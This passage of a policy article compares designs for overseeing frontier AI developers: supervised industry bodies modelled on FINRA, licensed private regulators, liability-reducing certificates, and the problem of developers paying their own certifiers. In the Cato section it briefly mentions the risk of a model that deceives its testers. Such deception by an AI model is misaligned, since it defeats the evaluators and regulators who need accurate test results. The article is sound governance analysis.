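Supporters of all three designs argue that private experts know more about AI than officials and can revise rules faster than a legislature. The designs differ most in what a company can do if it wants a weaker rule. Depending on the design, it could try to outvote the other members of an industry body, look for a lenient private regulator, or decline a certificate.

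### A supervised industry body

The model for a supervised industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In an earlier article, Thomas explains that more than 3,000 competing firms must belong to FINRA and that their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA can suspend brokers or ban them for life, and they can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. Small rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

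Thomas first proposed such a body for frontier AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped prepare a plan for a frontier regulator that would answer to the SEC. The Joint Commitment of September was a looser arrangement in which developers agreed to meet regularly about standards.

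These proposals left out many of the details that determine whether an industry body is strict, and Thomas's July article tries to supply them. Every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join the body. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. Developers would elect the industry members as a group, because a company with its own seat could more easily push for rules that hurt its rivals. A new independent member would need support from a majority of the independent members and a majority of the industry members.

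The government supervisor, built around CAISI, could ask the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date. If the body did not respond adequately, the supervisor could write the rule itself. Thomas expects that without this threat, the industry would write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. The electricity industry's supervised body faces a weaker threat because its federal supervisor can order it to propose a standard but cannot impose consequences for a poor one.

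Examiners would check developers' work from selecting training data to monitoring models after release. They would also test models used only inside a company, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents involved models not yet on sale. The body would need to pay its engineers about $1 million a year, far above government salaries. Thomas proposes funding the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer controls its budget.

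Foreign developers would have to meet the same rules but would have no vote on them. American cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until it had been found to meet the rules. This would cover most business use, but Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still obtain the model.

Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, expects industry bodies to become important even if Congress does nothing. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge federal agencies, and AI policy changes with each president. An industry body could write enforceable rules, audit its members and expel or decertify those that break them. The government could support it by buying AI only from companies that meet the body's standards. Gavoor considers antitrust law the main limit on such a body. This is partly why Thomas wants a statute, which could exempt safety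 coordination from antitrust law and make membership compulsory.

The government could use its purchases to influence the largest developers, but a company that sells mostly to consumers might give up federal contracts rather than accept a costly rule. Gavoor's proposal is therefore easier to start, while Thomas's is better suited to developers that refuse to join.

### The case against copying FINRA

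The main criticism comes from the Cato Institute, which opposes letting one private body write rules, investigate companies, judge them and block their models. It bases its argument on the history of securities regulation. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. An early SEC chairman compared the government's power to a shotgun kept "behind the door". After failures of self-regulation, Congress expanded the SEC's power in 1975, and federal officials have controlled more of the rules and disciplinary decisions since then.

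Under the Constitution, Congress cannot give coercive power to a private body without government supervision. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would face similar legal challenges. The Cato essay concludes that more supervision makes the body lawful but removes the speed that was its main attraction.

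In an April article, Thomas wanted small changes, such as an updated test, to take effect at once. In a July article, Thomas wrote that the supervisor must approve every new rule, because the Constitution forbids private rules from taking effect without government approval. Deadlines for the supervisor would reduce the delay, but a body that must wait for approval loses part of its advantage over an ordinary agency.

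People who want strict rules have less reason to object to growing federal control. The SEC's history can also be read as a success, in which the government learned where private enforcement failed and took over enforcement there. Thomas argues that Congress could in theory give a normal agency high salaries, industry funding and fast procedures, but has never done so.

The Cato essay proposes several smaller bodies, each under an agency with expertise in its field. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set the minimum tests for all of them, and only government could impose fines or block a model. This suits companies with single-purpose tools, which would not have to meet standards for unrelated dangers. But general-purpose developers would need approval from several bodies for the same model,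 and a danger that fitted none of them, such as a model that deceives its testers, might receive little attention.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to hire one. Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Clark co-founded and helps run Anthropic, a company the proposal would regulate.

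The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. Private regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most reliable way to achieve it. Developers would be required to have a regulator but could switch between them. If one regulator invented a better test for hidden dangerous abilities, it could sell the test to developers without waiting for officials to rewrite a rule.

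The design works best when the government can measure the result. A licensed regulator for driverless cars could aim to keep injuries below a set number per million miles. Nobody can set a comparable target for chatbot-assisted biological attacks, because a good regulator and a bad one might both see none for years. Thomas adds that the government would have to run its own tests to check private regulators' results, and so would repeat much of their work.

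How the government pays private regulators also affects how hard they look for problems. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game in which AI companies and private regulators copy whichever behaviour earns the most. They found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies can defeat the purpose of a market for private regulation.

Suppose careful testing costs a regulator $2 million a year, and the government pays the regulator $10 million for each violation it catches. Developers learn that the regulator is careful and stop breaking the rules. The regulator then catches nobody and loses $2 million a year, so it cuts its testing, and developers start taking risks again.

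Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If the payment is $5 million a year, a careful regulator keeps $3 million even when every developer behaves well. A careless one saves $2 million on testing but risks losing the whole $5 million. Carefulness pays as long as the chance of being found out is above:

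cost of careful testing ÷ payment = 2 ÷ 5 = 40 percent

Doubling the payment to $10 million lowers that figure to 20 percent. The government therefore needs to recheck only enough tests to make carelessness risky. This partly answers Thomas's objection, but it leaves the harder problem of dangers that neither the private regulator nor the government knows how to detect.

### Certificates that reduce liability

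Under a lighter design, developers can choose to have their safety work certified in exchange for protection in court. Fathom has turned the policy writer Dean Ball's version of this idea into model legislation.

California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in 2026. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has gone further than any other state. Its law, passed in the spring, created a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five certifiers. A certificate will help a company defend itself in court but will not fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

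According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the design's strength is that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard are "three separate entities". The design also gives developers legal certainty that an ordinary duty of care does not.

The legal protection a certificate offers matters only to a company that fears lawsuits. If a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and a certificate would cut that to $20 million, it would spend up to $30 million a year to qualify. But if courts decide that developers are not responsible for their users' crimes, protection from such claims will be worth almost nothing, and developers will have no reason to seek a certificate for their safeguards against misuse. Protection is also worth almost nothing against damages so large that the developer could never pay them.

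Certification therefore fits specialists and ordinary product faults better than catastrophes. One lawsuit could ruin a small maker of health software, and its hospital customers might ask for the certificate anyway. Even then, victims of a certified product lose some of their right to compensation, so the public gains only if certification prevents more harm than the lost liability would have prevented.

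Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme cannot stop a race, because the most reckless developer can stay out. A related proposal would certify companies as groups. If one member's failure led the state to decertify the group, every member would lose its protection. That would give members a reason to watch one another, as sharing an insurer does for nuclear utilities. But the pressure weakens if a group has only two or three members.

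### Developers who choose and pay their own certifiers

LawAI's main objection applies to licensed regulators as well as voluntary certificates, because in both designs developers would usually choose and pay the organisation that judges them. A certifier that fails a large developer's model may lose that customer to a more lenient competitor. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had the same flaw because it required the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. The Joint Commitment also has it, since each company hires its own auditor.

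Certifiers' financial dependence on the companies they assess is a worse problem in frontier AI than in most industries because there are only a few developers. If a certifier has four customers that pay equal fees, failing one could cost it a quarter of its revenue, whereas a certifier of hospital software with 400 such customers would lose 0.25%. Tech Policy Press points out that many organisations that assess general-purpose models are small, which makes them more vulnerable to this dependence.

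The threat of losing a licence gives certifiers a reason to be strict, but only if the government notices bad work. Legislators could reduce the conflict of interest by having an agency assign certifiers to developers and pay the certifiers from a common fund. The government would then control the fee, so it could use the payment rule that Bova and colleagues recommend. Developers could still lobby the agency, but they could not dismiss a certifier for being strict.

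LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. This gives the insurer a stronger reason to be accurate than a certifier that has already been paid. The advantage is smaller for catastrophes that would cost more than the insurer's assets.
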